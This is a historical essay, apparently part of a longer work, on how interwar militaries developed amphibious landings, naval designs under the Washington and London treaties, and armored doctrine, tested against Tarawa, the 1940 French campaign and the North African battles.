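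Much of this was theory. Shaw notes in *Opening Moves* that the writers assumed suitable ships, boats and trained troops would be available later. General James Breckinridge, who ran the schools, said they had been "largely groping in the dark".

They were least sure about naval gunfire. Naval guns fire on a nearly flat path, so a small error could drop a shell among the boats, and armor-piercing shells buried themselves in sand before exploding. Major Charles Barrett, who by one colleague's account wrote two-thirds of the manual, had described the worst difficulty in a private letter of 1931. If enemy machine guns opened fire at 1,500 yards and the ships saw them at once, boats moving at eight knots would leave the ships two or three minutes at most to shell the beach. An alert enemy would wait until the men were climbing out, when the ships could not help at all. Barrett saw no answer except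 a prearranged timetable, and the manual prescribed one. It acknowledged that the gap between the end of the bombardment and the first landing would be "inherently large". Hemler counts 28 pages in the manual on the supporting ships and less than one on coordinating their fire.

### Seven years of practice landings

The Navy and Marines tried out the manual every winter from 1935 to 1941, on Culebra and nearby Vieques or on San Clemente, off California. They held a larger exercise at New River, North Carolina, in the summer of 1941.

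For years the exercises barely tested supply. The Navy had few suitable transports, so the marines could not load ships as they would in war, and they landed only small amounts of food, fuel and ammunition. One officer remembered that in January 1941 the shore party for a whole brigade "consisted of one elderly major and two small piles of ammunition boxes". When the marines landed more at New River, supply went badly, even though they brought ashore no more than three days' worth of anything except food. General Holland Smith, who commanded the landing force, blamed a shortage of labor and the division of authority between the two beach parties. In January 1942 the Corps added a battalion of about 700 men to each division to handle supplies, and that August the Navy merged the two parties under the landing force.

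Gunfire practice was too safe to expose the problem Barrett had described. Flags stood for enemy troops and wooden targets for bunkers, and while marines were ashore the umpires often made the ships fire at a different beach or island. In 1938 one officer proposed requiring troops to request fire from the ships, calling it "an intricate problem for which we lack much preparation". Crews did learn which shells suited which targets, and in 1941 Marine artillery officers replaced untrained sailors as observers on the beach. But naval planners worried about shore guns, submarines and aircraft, so they wanted ships to fire briefly from long range while moving at high speed. Such fire might suppress defenders across an area but would rarely destroy a bunker.

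Aircraft had similar trouble. A squadron officer wrote in 1938 that the training value of one exercise was "practically nil". In Nicaragua, Marine pilots in slow, open aircraft could find a machine gun by its sound, but by 1940 pilots in faster planes could not always tell friendly hills from enemy ones. A report from Culebra described the airmen at one stage as "impartial in their attack". Radio was still less reliable than cloth panels on the ground, and requests for air support moved slowly through regimental and brigade headquarters.

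### Finding a boat

The exercises helped the development of landing craft most, because everyone present could see when a boat failed. In 1937 five standard Navy boats foundered in a four-foot surf at San Clemente. According to *Development of Landing Craft*, the next chapter of the official history, replacements were hard to design because the Navy expected to carry marines in battleships and cruisers, whose lifting gear could handle boats of only 30 feet and five tons. Modified fishing boats did better in surf, but men had to drop ten feet from the bow to the beach.

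Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boat builder, designed a shallow-draft boat in 1926 for trappers and oil drillers. It had a tunnel to protect the propeller and a rounded bow that could run up onto a bank and slide off again. The Navy tested one in 1938, and marines preferred it in the exercises of 1939 and 1940, but the Bureau of Construction and Repair, which designed the Navy's boats, favored its own version. The Navy split its first order of 64 boats between the two designs, then made a 36-foot Higgins boat the standard in September 1940, when larger transports could carry it.

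Troops still had to climb over the sides of Higgins's boats. In April 1941 a Marine officer showed Higgins a photograph of a Japanese landing craft with a bow ramp. Lieutenant Victor Krulak had submitted the photograph with a 1937 report on Japanese landings at Shanghai. Higgins built a version with a ramp at his own expense, and it passed its tests within two months.

The dispute over boats to carry tanks lasted longer. The Navy had ordered 1,100 tank lighters of the Bureau's design before testing that design against Higgins's in rough water in the spring of 1942. The Bureau's lighter took on water and nearly overturned, while the Higgins lighter landed its tank. The Bureau hastily told the shipyards to switch to the Higgins design.

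The tracked landing vehicle came from outside the program. Donald Roebling, a wealthy engineer, built the "Alligator" in 1935 for rescues in the Florida swamps, using its tracks as paddles. An admiral saw it in *Life* magazine in 1937 and showed the article to a Marine general. The Navy refused to buy one in 1938 to save money, but ordered it in quantity after testing a military version in 1940. Shaw writes that its ability to cross the coral reefs around most Pacific islands was not part of the original idea.

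### Guadalcanal and Tarawa

On 7 August 1942 more than 10,000 marines landed on Guadalcanal with almost no opposition on the beach, so the first day tested organization more than firepower. The boats arrived as the manual prescribed, but supplies piled up on the beach because there were too few men to move them. After the naval defeat off Savo Island two nights later, the transports left with much of their cargo still aboard. The Navy had been right to worry about ships waiting off a beach, and the slow unloading had kept the transports there longer.

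The first large test against a strongly fortified beach came on 20 November 1943 at Tarawa, in the Gilbert Islands. The 2nd Marine Division took Betio, the main islet, in 76 hours. Alexander's *Across the Reef* lists 3,407 American casualties: 1,027 dead, 88 missing and presumed dead, and 2,292 wounded. Marine losses were comparable to those in the entire six-month Guadalcanal campaign. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that 4,690 of the garrison died and that the Americans captured 146 men.

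Walker, in an article for the Warfare History Network, writes that pilots who knew the islands predicted five feet of water over the reef at high tide, about a foot more than a Higgins boat needed. A New Zealand officer who had sailed there for 15 years correctly warned that November tides were often lower. The first waves crossed the reef in tracked vehicles, but the boats could not cross, and men waded hundreds of yards under fire. Survivors agreed that the tracked vehicles made the difference between victory and defeat, though only 35 of the 125 were left at the end.

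The manual's main claim held up at Tarawa, since a trained force did take a fortified island from the sea. Its treatment of the crossing as part of the attack was also sound. But the bombardment did much less damage than planners expected and stopped too long before the troops landed. Radios failed, partly because they were not waterproof, and tank commanders had to climb out under fire to talk to the infantry. Afterward the marines asked for slow fire aimed at particular targets, at least 300 tracked vehicles per division, and swimmers to survey reefs in advance. The Navy also introduced ships built for commanding landings. The attack on the Marshalls began ten weeks later, and Alexander writes that the Americans took similar targets there faster and with fewer losses.

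Some of these lessons were already known. Barrett had described the gap in covering fire in 1931, and the 1938 report had recommended the missing practice. As with the Navy's torpedoes, a known weakness went uncorrected until battle because exercises were kept safe and cheap. The planners were partly gambling on the tide, because they wanted surprise and did not want to wait.

### Japan and Britain

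Japan led in landing craft in the 1930s. Its forces were using boats with bow ramps at Shanghai in 1937, four years before Higgins built one. The Japanese army also paid for the *Shinshu Maru*, a ship built in secret in 1934–35 that could carry 2,200 troops and 29 large landing craft, according to Navypedia. The Naval Historical Society of Australia describes loaded craft leaving two at a time through doors in the stern. The U.S. War Department's bulletin *Task Forces for Landing Operations* (1942) praised the way Japan's army, navy and aircraft worked together. But the Japanese preferred to land by surprise where the defense was weak, and their first attempt on Wake Island, in December 1941, failed against a few coastal guns. The Americans were slower to get boats, but they were preparing to land against stronger defenses.

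Britain did less than either, though historians no longer accept that Gallipoli made it give up on landings. In 1938 it set up a small center for all three services under Captain L. E. H. Maund, who thought the Gallipoli campaign had failed for lack of technique, equipment and belief. The center had little money or time before the war, but British ideas shaped most of the later Allied landing ships, including the large ship that landed tanks directly on a beach.

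### Survival and foresight

The marines had a strong interest in believing that landings could work. They came out of the First World War famous but without an agreed role, and Soneson (2024) places Ellis's study in a period when Congress doubted whether to fund them. In 1931 and 1932 the Navy's General Board spent a year examining whether the country needed a Marine Corps and, if so, how large it should be. As late as 1935 the Corps briefly lost the landing mission on paper, according to *Development of Medical Doctrine for Amphibious Warfare*.

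Self-interest only partly explains the marines' work on landings. Ellis had written around 1913 that marines would have to take islands from Japan, and anyone who read the Orange plan could see the need. Self-interest better explains why the marines did the work while the Army, which had other roles, left it mostly to them.

It may also have made them too confident in public. Barrett's 1931 board reported that, with enough good boats and trained crews, crossing the water offered "no particular disadvantage in itself". That October he wrote the letter explaining why gunfire might not protect the men in those boats. Airmen who promised to win wars by bombing had a similar motive to overstate their case. But the marines had to land in front of the Navy every winter, and they could not deny failures such as the five boats that foundered in a four-foot surf.

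## Naval treaties as a test of what limits do to innovation

The marines were learning to capture bases partly because the United States had promised in the Washington naval treaty of 1922 not to build new ones in the western Pacific. The treaty was the first of three agreements that limited the major navies between the wars. The American, British and Japanese navies had to follow the same rules with very different budgets and different wars in mind, so the treaties are a rough natural experiment (a comparison that nobody designed) in how limits affect innovation.

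### What the treaties limited

By 1921 the three navies were about to enter an expensive race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more lightly armored battlecruisers. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, quote Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, head of the Japanese navy, as saying of competition with the United States that "we are simply not up to it". At the Washington Conference the three powers agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage, although its strategists doubted that this was enough to win a battle. In return, Katō obtained a freeze on bases in much of the Pacific, as Roger Dingman explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

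The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the official text. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not begin one for ten years. Carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, though each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons from capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but their number was unlimited. The treaty also froze fortifications, naval bases and repair facilities in the Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not in Hawaii, Singapore or Japan proper.

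Negotiators at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for cruisers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936 and limited the number or tonnage of smaller warships, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships.

| Limit | United States | British Empire | Japan | France and Italy, each |
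|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 (ships) | 18 | 15 | 12 | No limit |
| Light cruisers, 1930 (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | No limit |
| Destroyers, 1930 (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | No limit |
| Submarines, 1930 (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | No limit |

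In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates demanded equality with Britain and the United States at a second London conference, and walked out in January 1936 when they did not get it. Britain, France and the United States then signed a weaker treaty, whose terms are in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It lowered the size limit for carriers to 23,000 tons, and would have lowered the limit for battleship guns to 14 inches if Japan had agreed to the same rule. It also dropped the limits on each navy's total tonnage, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019).

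### Kuehn's argument

The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought the US Navy would have been readier for the Second World War if the country had never signed a naval treaty. John Kuehn, a former naval aviator who teaches military history, argues nearly the opposite in *Agents of Innovation* (2009), a U.S. Naval Institute interview in which he summarizes his book. The book is about the General Board, which had the most say over what ships the Navy designed. After the Washington treaty, the board wrote a statement of naval policy based explicitly on the new limits, and the Navy distributed it throughout the fleet.

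Kuehn thinks the base freeze mattered most, because it made the board plan a fleet that could cross the Pacific and fight there with almost no bases on land. Pearlman (2010), in a review that shares the book's title, *Agents of Innovation*, adds that because the Navy could not build battleships, it put more time, money and imagination into carriers and submarines.

### Carriers from unfinished battlecruisers

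The best example is the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The United States was building both as battlecruisers in 1922, when it could no longer finish them as planned, and it completed them as carriers in 1927. Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, writes that the carriers existed only because of the treaty, and points out that they were 3,000 tons over the limit. Their size mattered because the smaller *Langley* could not have launched the 1929 raid on Panama.

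Britain also converted two light battlecruisers, the *Courageous* and *Glorious*, and Japan converted two unfinished capital ships, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that navies did this partly because they had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly used their carrier allowances.

Navies were already building carriers before the treaty, however. It classed all carriers in service or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, including the British *Argus* and *Hermes*, the Japanese *Hōshō* and the American *Langley*. The US Joint Board had also called for carriers before the Washington conference met. But because of the treaty, the US Navy probably got large carriers years before Congress would otherwise have provided them. The first American ship designed as a carrier from the start, the *Ranger*, was not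 begun until 1931 and was less than half the size of the *Saratoga*.

Hoffman's account of the Navy's budget requests suggests that, without the treaty, the General Board would have spent more on battleships and less on carriers. After 1922 the Navy regularly asked for carriers, but the board ranked them last and modernizing old battleships first. From 1934, with the end of the limits in sight, the Navy always asked for more battleships than carriers. This record also weakens the case that the board championed new ideas.

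The tonnage limits also made some carriers worse. The *Wasp*, begun in 1936, had to be small because other ships had used up most of the American allowance. Once Japan was free of the treaties, it began the *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, of 25,000 tons each, which Somogyi and Blanton consider a successful balance of aircraft capacity, speed and defensive armament. The American *Essex* class was also larger than the 1936 treaty allowed. The limits helped navies gain experience with carriers early, but designers produced better carriers without them.

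### Planning for a Pacific without bases

According to Dingman, in 1925 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended making up for the loss of forward bases with modernized battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. His recommendations are good evidence that the freeze affected what the Navy wanted to build. Destroyers were the hardest to adapt, according to The National Interest's *Naval History's Hidden Lesson*, because the fleet needed many of them and they had to cross long distances.

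Floating docks are a weaker example. Kuehn says the General Board became especially attached to them, but the idea was much older than the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Movable Base* (1904) described the military importance of a floating dock that the United States had recently provided for in the Philippines. The board's interest also didn't produce many docks in peacetime, as the repair problem in the 1933 Newport game showed.

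The Navy built its large fleet of floating docks during the war, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II*. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that one of them, ABSD-1, traveled to the Philippines in ten sections in the summer of 1945, and that crews had reassembled it by mid-September. Kuehn credits the treaty with prompting the blueprint for such a fleet, but not with most of the ships and equipment.

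The United States probably would not have built strong Pacific bases even if the treaty had allowed them. The government was free to fortify Hawaii but, Hoffman writes, provided almost no money for it, so Congress would probably not have paid to fortify Guam either. The main effect of the freeze may have been that officers stopped hoping for a base on Guam and designed ships on the assumption that they would have none.

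### Treaty cruisers and a ship nobody built

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and navies soon began building "treaty cruisers" up to the maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. Japan also understated the size of some new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons.

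The arms-control writer Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), calls the ten-year pause in battleship building a "fiction" because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, thinks arms-control agreements typically shift competition in this way. "Fiction" is too strong, since Japan completed no new battleships during the pause, and cruisers were much smaller than the battleships the treaty had stopped. The cruiser race is also poor evidence that limits encourage innovation, because navies were mostly building more of a familiar kind of ship.

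The flight-deck cruiser, part cruiser and part carrier, was a more original response. American delegates proposed it at the 1930 London conference because their navy was short of carrier tonnage, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1941). The treaty let a navy fit landing decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting the ships as carriers. For the United States this was about 81,000 tons, equal to 60 percent of its carrier allowance.

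The Navy never built a flight deck cruiser. In 1933 the retired Admiral Hilary Jones called the ship "a hermaphrodite" with the weaknesses of both types, according to a blog page, Last Stand on Zombie Island's *Flying Deck Cruiser*. Reeves, who had done so much for carriers, opposed it too. Designers were still working on the idea in December 1939. The Naval Historical Center's *Proposed Flight Deck Cruiser* shows their 12,000-ton design from that month, with three 8-inch guns and 24 to 36 aircraft. Kuehn counts the project as a sign of innovation, and it does show that the board would consider unusual designs, but the Navy had spent years on a ship that first appealed to it because of a gap in the treaty rules.

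### Was the treaty or the budget the real limit?

Critics of Kuehn's argument can reply that Congress would have kept the fleet small without any treaty. Hoffman's figures support this objection. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorized one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. President Herbert Hoover requested no new ships. In 1936 the total tonnage of completed American carriers was still more than 50,000 tons below the treaty limit, while Japan had nearly reached its own limit.

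Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had prevented the building of warships, and that the public had supported them. He was defending his own work, but the numbers support his claim. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* likewise finds that naval strategists adjusted to the treaties far more easily than to neglect by Congress.

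A limit on total tonnage explains little about a navy that stays well below it, so Kuehn's argument has to rest on the ban on new battleships, the base freeze and the limits on individual ships, which did affect American decisions. Pearlman reads Kuehn as saying that officers who could no longer count on having the bigger navy were willing to listen to any serious reform. Tight budgets may have caused some of that openness.

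Scarcity did not reliably make the Navy inventive, though. In *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn*, a 2019 episode of the podcast Acquisition Talk, Kuehn himself blames the failures of American torpedoes on "a completely inadequate testing program".

### Japan's different answer

Limits alone do not explain good innovation, since Japan had a smaller allowance than Britain or the United States but did not gain the most. Kuehn attributes the difference to organization. In Pearlman's summary, the U.S. Navy's General Board was collegial and open to ideas from almost any rank, while the British and Japanese navies were hierarchical and divided into factions. Dingman, who draws on Kuehn, thinks the Washington treaty prolonged British naval superiority and so reinforced the conservatism of British admirals. He writes that Japanese leaders cared too much about exact ratios and a single decisive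 battle, and neglected intelligence and defense against submarines.

The Japanese navy innovated under the treaty limits at least as boldly as the American navy did, but it aimed much of this work at a single decisive battle. It developed a better torpedo than any the Americans had, which American intelligence largely missed, and trained hard for night battles. Hoffman attributes its early victories around Guadalcanal to superior tactics, training and weapons, none of which depended on the extra tonnage in its cruisers. It also built nearly all the carriers the treaty allowed.

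The treaty was probably not the main reason for that aim. Hoffman calculates that without an agreement Japan would have had about 55 percent of American capital-ship strength, instead of the 60 percent it accepted. Japanese officers would have needed a way to beat a larger fleet in any case.

Japan built the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships in history, as part of the same effort to make up for smaller numbers with better ships. They were about twice the size the Washington treaty allowed. Japan began designing them in 1934 but laid down the first in 1937, after the treaties had expired, so they did not break the limits. Dingman considers them a waste of money. Some navies would have built similarly excessive ships in the 1920s if they had been free to and able to afford them.

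### The missing comparison

A proper experiment would need a major navy with no treaty limits, and there was none. The Washington treaty bound France and Italy, and the Versailles treaty bound Germany. The Soviet Union signed neither the Washington treaty nor the London treaties, but its navy was too weak to make a useful comparison.

The years before and after the naval treaties offer the closest available comparison for judging how the limits affected innovation. Britain developed the carrier during the First World War without a treaty, so innovation did not require one. After 1936, navies built both better carriers and bigger battleships. But navies had far more money in both periods than in the 1920s, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the limits from the effect of the budgets.

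Comparing the three largest navies raises a similar problem, because they had different enemies and distances to cover, and only the British had lost control of their aircraft to a separate air force. Kuehn may be right that the General Board's way of working explains why the Americans adapted so well, but three cases are too few and too different to test this. Historians can trace the *Lexington* to a particular clause of the treaty, but they cannot show whether the American fleet of 1941 would have been better or worse without it.

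## Army maneuvers and the development of armored forces

The Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks. Even so, in 1940 the German army used tanks more effectively than the British and French, who had been free to build and test them for twenty years. All the major armies could study the battles of 1918, and most tried out ideas about tanks in exercises. They reached different conclusions partly because they had different soldiers and expected different wars.

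### Britain's early lead

In the 1920s Britain had good tanks and the best-known theorists of tank warfare. Colonel J. F. C. Fuller, who had planned tank operations in the First World War, and Captain Basil Liddell Hart, who became a military journalist, wanted fast tanks to drive past the enemy's front line and attack the headquarters behind it. Fuller thought infantry and artillery would be "interested spectators" of the opening clash between tanks. Liddell Hart expected the tank to "swallow" the infantryman, the field gunner and the engineer. Both also argued that their proposals would bring savings, and Fuller claimed that in a great war one new division would be worth at least four old ones.

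In 1927 the British army formed the Experimental Mechanized Force, the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) describes its performance over two seasons of exercises. In the last large exercise of 1927 it had to seize high ground, but the opposing infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The next year the same division, with some tanks and armored cars of its own, fought it to a stalemate. Reports on the exercises contained repeated warnings that tanks would need supporting fire against anti-tank guns. Sir George Milne, the head of the army, nevertheless told the force that it was working "on absolutely the right lines".

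The trials were a weak test of the armored force. A single experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's annual budget for tank experiments, so the force had too few suitable vehicles, and those it had often broke down. The director of the maneuvers said openly that he had designed the 1928 exercises to bring out the force's limitations. Nobody knew how well anti-tank guns would work, so troops used flags to represent them. Liddell Hart fairly objected that flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", but he was wrong to claim that no infantry division could afford enough real guns to protect itself on every side.

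By 1934 Britain had a permanent tank brigade under Percy Hobart, who wanted it to strike deep behind enemy lines with almost no other troops. George Lindsay, another tank officer, preferred a mechanized division of all arms. In a three-day exercise, Lindsay commanded their combined units, which had to break through an unmechanized infantry division and destroy its supply and command centers. But the defenders sent motorized troops behind him and blocked his retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. Tank officers blamed Lindsay's leadership, and Hobart's idea prevailed. The exercise may have done harm, because Lindsay's mixed force was closer to what later worked in battle.

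A War Office committee under General Walter Kirke did not report on the lessons of the First World War until October 1932, and most officers saw only an edited version. In *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, the historian David French (2001) argues that British doctrine developed continuously through the 1920s. He disagrees with critics, who often cite the report's delay as proof that the army had ignored the war.

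### Germany practices without tanks

The Germans had begun the same work in 1919 with Seeckt's committees. Their findings went into a manual on combined arms, which the army issued in two parts in 1921 and 1923. It covered tanks and aircraft, so officers studied how to fight with a modern army instead of the one they had. In a 1922 exercise in the Harz mountains, the army experimented with motor vehicles to make a small force more mobile. Murray quotes Seeckt's comment that "there is still much that is not clear" about the vehicles' tactical use. Seeckt ordered all staffs to make the report on the exercise available for lectures and study.

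From 1929 to 1933, a secret school at Kazan in the Soviet Union gave a small number of Germans experience with real tanks. The school had too few tanks for large exercises, so the German army worked out most of its armored doctrine with dummy tanks. British maneuvers also influenced German officers, who by 1929 were training to use tank formations independently of infantry on foot.

The German army also dropped two bold ideas. Seeckt had hoped that a small professional force could strike before a larger enemy mobilized, but the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 convinced the army that his estimates were exaggerated. Some officers proposed using guerrillas to delay an invader, but this failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. By 1932 the army had settled on using tanks within a mechanized force of all arms.

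The German army's 1933 manual, *Truppenführung* ("Troop Leadership"), gave junior commanders wide freedom in how they carried out an order. The army formed its first three panzer divisions in October 1935. Each combined tanks with motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns. Kuo notes that the divisions still had too many tanks for their infantry, but their tank crews trained to work with the other arms. When the crews met enemy tanks, they were supposed to pull back and lure the enemy onto hidden anti-tank guns.

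### The French methodical battle

Under the French doctrine of methodical battle, senior commanders set the objectives and timetable beforehand, leaving junior officers few decisions to make. Infantry and slow tanks advanced a kilometer or two behind an artillery barrage, stopped while the gunners adjusted their fire, and advanced again. After a few kilometers, they waited for the guns to move up.

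This was a reasonable way for France to fight. It resembled the step-by-step attacks that had beaten Germany in 1918. After 1928 conscripts served only a year, and French officers doubted that such inexperienced men could carry out complicated attacks under fire. According to 1914-1918-online, the shorter service weakened the case for offensive tactics, which many French officers had favored after the war. Officers had also seen what heavy losses could do to an army in 1917, when soldiers mutinied after a disastrous offensive.

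In the mid-1930s the French formed a light mechanized division, a cavalry unit with a mix of arms much like a panzer division's. But a new manual in 1936 kept most of the 1921 doctrine of methodical battle, although tanks had become much faster. The doctrine's main weakness was that it depended on having time to prepare each step.

### Soviet deep operations

Russian officers had fought the First World War on a front that was less crowded than the western one, and armies there had kept moving. Cavalry had also won battles by maneuver in the civil war that followed. Soviet theorists read Fuller and Liddell Hart in translation and followed the British trials, but they did not believe that shock alone would make a large army collapse. Mikhail Tukhachevsky and Viktor Triandafillov expected a long war, which the Red Army would have to win through a series of operations by all arms.

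In "deep battle", infantry, artillery and tanks would attack the front line while aircraft bombed strongpoints and reserves and parachutists landed in the rear. More tanks and motorized infantry would then advance through the gap. "Deep operations" applied the same idea to a whole campaign. The Red Army formed its first mechanized corps in 1932. It showed foreign observers more than 1,000 tanks and a drop of about 1,200 parachutists in maneuvers near Kiev in 1935.

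1914-1918-online calls this the most realistic of the interwar doctrines. The large Soviet offensives of 1943–45 support that view, but the army of the 1930s never tried the doctrine in a major war. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937 and purged much of the officer corps. The surviving officers had an unfinished doctrine that few of them understood well, and it was dangerous to defend Tukhachevsky's ideas.

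### What observers learned from Spain

Soviet, German and Italian tanks fought in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39. On 29 October 1936, fifteen Soviet T-26 tanks drove through the town of Seseña, south of Madrid, and did considerable damage, but the Republican infantry did not follow and the tanks had to withdraw. Officers who favored armored formations could conclude that a few tanks had penetrated an enemy position and that infantry on foot was too slow to help them, while those who wanted tanks to stay with the infantry could answer that the tanks had captured nothing.

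In October 1937, nearly 50 fast Soviet tanks attacked at Fuentes de Ebro with infantry riding on them. The attackers lost more than a third of the tanks to guns and soft ground. The losses looked like evidence that anti-tank guns had beaten the tank, but they could equally have been evidence against attacking without proper reconnaissance or artillery support.

Most foreign observers of the Spanish Civil War found support for what they already believed. French officers saw more reason to advance behind artillery. The German tank general Heinz Guderian wrote in 1937 that the fighting was too small in scale to test armored forces. He was right, though this view also suited him as an advocate of tanks. The war was more useful for testing weapons. The Germans learned that their Panzer I, which had only machine guns, could not fight the Soviet T-26 tank, and that their 88-millimeter anti-aircraft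 gun worked well against ground targets.

The Soviet commander Dmitry Pavlov came home from Spain doubtful about large independent tank formations. In November 1939 the Red Army broke up its mechanized corps, by then called tank corps, partly because of the experience in Spain and partly because two of them had run short of fuel and clogged the roads when Soviet troops occupied eastern Poland that September. Not every Soviet officer agreed. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* describes a study by Georgii Isserson, finished in June 1940, which treated the German campaign in Poland as close to a military revolution. After France fell, the Red Army began forming mechanized corps again, but they were still incomplete when Germany invaded in 1941.

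### May 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks. France had about 3,300 facing them, and its allies had several hundred more. Nearly 1,500 of the German tanks were light Panzer Is and IIs. The best French tanks had thicker armor and more powerful guns, but few had good radios, and in many the commander also had to load and fire the gun. In *Germany's New Form of War*, the historian Adam Tooze calls the belief that superior German technology won the campaign "a complete myth".

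The Germans put all their tanks in ten panzer divisions, while the French spread many of theirs among the infantry. Lloyd Clark thinks concentrated French tanks could have stopped the advance at several points, according to the New York Journal of Books review of his book *Blitzkrieg*. France did have three light mechanized divisions and three heavier armored divisions, but it had formed the heavier ones only since January, and its commanders scattered them or sent them in too late.

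The best Allied armies moved into Belgium, as the French had planned, while the main German armored force came through the Ardennes forest farther south. On 13 May three panzer divisions under Guderian tried to cross the Meuse River around Sedan. Only one of their six main crossings succeeded immediately. All the main crossings east of the town failed, but two squads, one led by an engineer sergeant, got across and gained a small foothold. Infantry did most of this fighting because the first tank regiment did not finish crossing until the next morning.

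Aircraft destroyed little on the ground, and the French Second Army reported losing only two tanks to them. But hours of bombing on 13 May badly shook the French infantry at Sedan, which helped the Germans cross the Meuse. The French division there planned a counterattack for that night but did not start until morning, when German tanks were already arriving. Its officers were trained in methodical battle, which required them to organize an attack fully before launching it, and they did not have time to do so.

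French troops did better against frontal attacks. At Gembloux in Belgium, infantry and artillery stopped two panzer divisions on 14 and 15 May. At Chagny, near Sedan, one French rifle company with some cavalry and anti-tank guns turned back most of a panzer division's tanks, which had attacked without their infantry. Guderian's tanks still reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Jennings (2024) points out in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* that they could keep going partly because the high command had given the armored group extra trucks carrying 4,800 tons of supplies.

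### Was blitzkrieg a plan?

Germany won this campaign so quickly that many people assumed it had spent years preparing a new kind of war, called blitzkrieg or "lightning war". In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, Frieser (2013) argues that the German victory was not inevitable and that both sides had sound armies and plans.

The history of the German plan supports him. General Erich von Manstein began pressing for the main attack to go through the Ardennes in late October 1939, after the war had started. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, at first opposed this. The staff examined the Ardennes route seriously only after a German aircraft carrying part of the existing plan came down in Belgium in January 1940, and war games then helped persuade them. During the campaign, Guderian broke out of Sedan against Halder's instructions,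 and Hitler grew so nervous about the exposed flank that he tried to slow the advance. Guderian later wrote that the success of the attack had seemed to him "almost a miracle".

Quarterly Review objects that much of what looks like luck was preparation. The Germans had deliberately put radios in their tanks and had long trained officers to use their initiative. Guderian set out many of the methods in his 1937 book, *Achtung – Panzer!* Hitler wrote in a memorandum of 9 October 1939 that tanks should keep moving and break through where the enemy was weak. These points are good, but they concern methods more than the plan. The article also argues that one side could not have been lucky so many times, but a single failure at Sedan might have given the French another day to bring up reserves.

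The German army had prepared for mobile battle since the 1920s, but it had not planned to defeat France in six weeks. *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, by Richardson, an American army officer, concludes that the German offensive was not a major breakthrough in how to conduct a campaign.

The Germans came to believe the legend themselves. They had rigorously examined their army's mistakes after defeating Poland, but showed little interest in doing so after defeating France. In 1941 they expected to beat the Soviet Union in 9 to 17 weeks.

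### Kuo's case against British armor

Kuo argues that British generals accepted too much of what tank enthusiasts wanted, contrary to the usual story that conservative generals held back the tank. In this account, the army had more territory to protect after 1918 but less money and fewer men, and tanks seemed to offer a cheap solution. The army therefore built armored forces and let older skills decline, without good evidence that tanks could replace them. By 1939 a British armored division had one infantry battalion, compared with the four that later became standard.

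Kuo tests this against the desert war in North Africa, where British forces usually had more tanks and guns than the Germans and Italians under Erwin Rommel.

| Battle | Dates | Result for the British |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Brevity | 15–16 May 1941 | Failed to reach the besieged port of Tobruk |
| Operation Battleaxe | 15–17 June 1941 | Failed again, with heavy tank losses |
| Operation Crusader | 18 November–30 December 1941 | Relieved Tobruk, with heavy tank losses |
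| Gazala | 26 May–21 June 1942 | Retreated into Egypt and lost Tobruk |
| First Alamein | 1–27 July 1942 | Stopped Rommel's advance, but counterattacks failed |
| Alam Halfa | 30 August–5 September 1942 | Stopped Rommel again |
| Second Alamein | 23 October–4 November 1942 | Won, with 13,110 casualties |

In the defeats, British tanks repeatedly charged anti-tank guns without artillery to suppress them. The Germans drew them onto these guns, as they had trained to do, and saved their own tanks for easier targets. In Crusader, the British spread their tanks out to protect infantry that had come to rely on them. At First Alamein, British and Commonwealth infantry captured positions at night, but their supporting arms failed to arrive and German tanks overran whole brigades at dawn.

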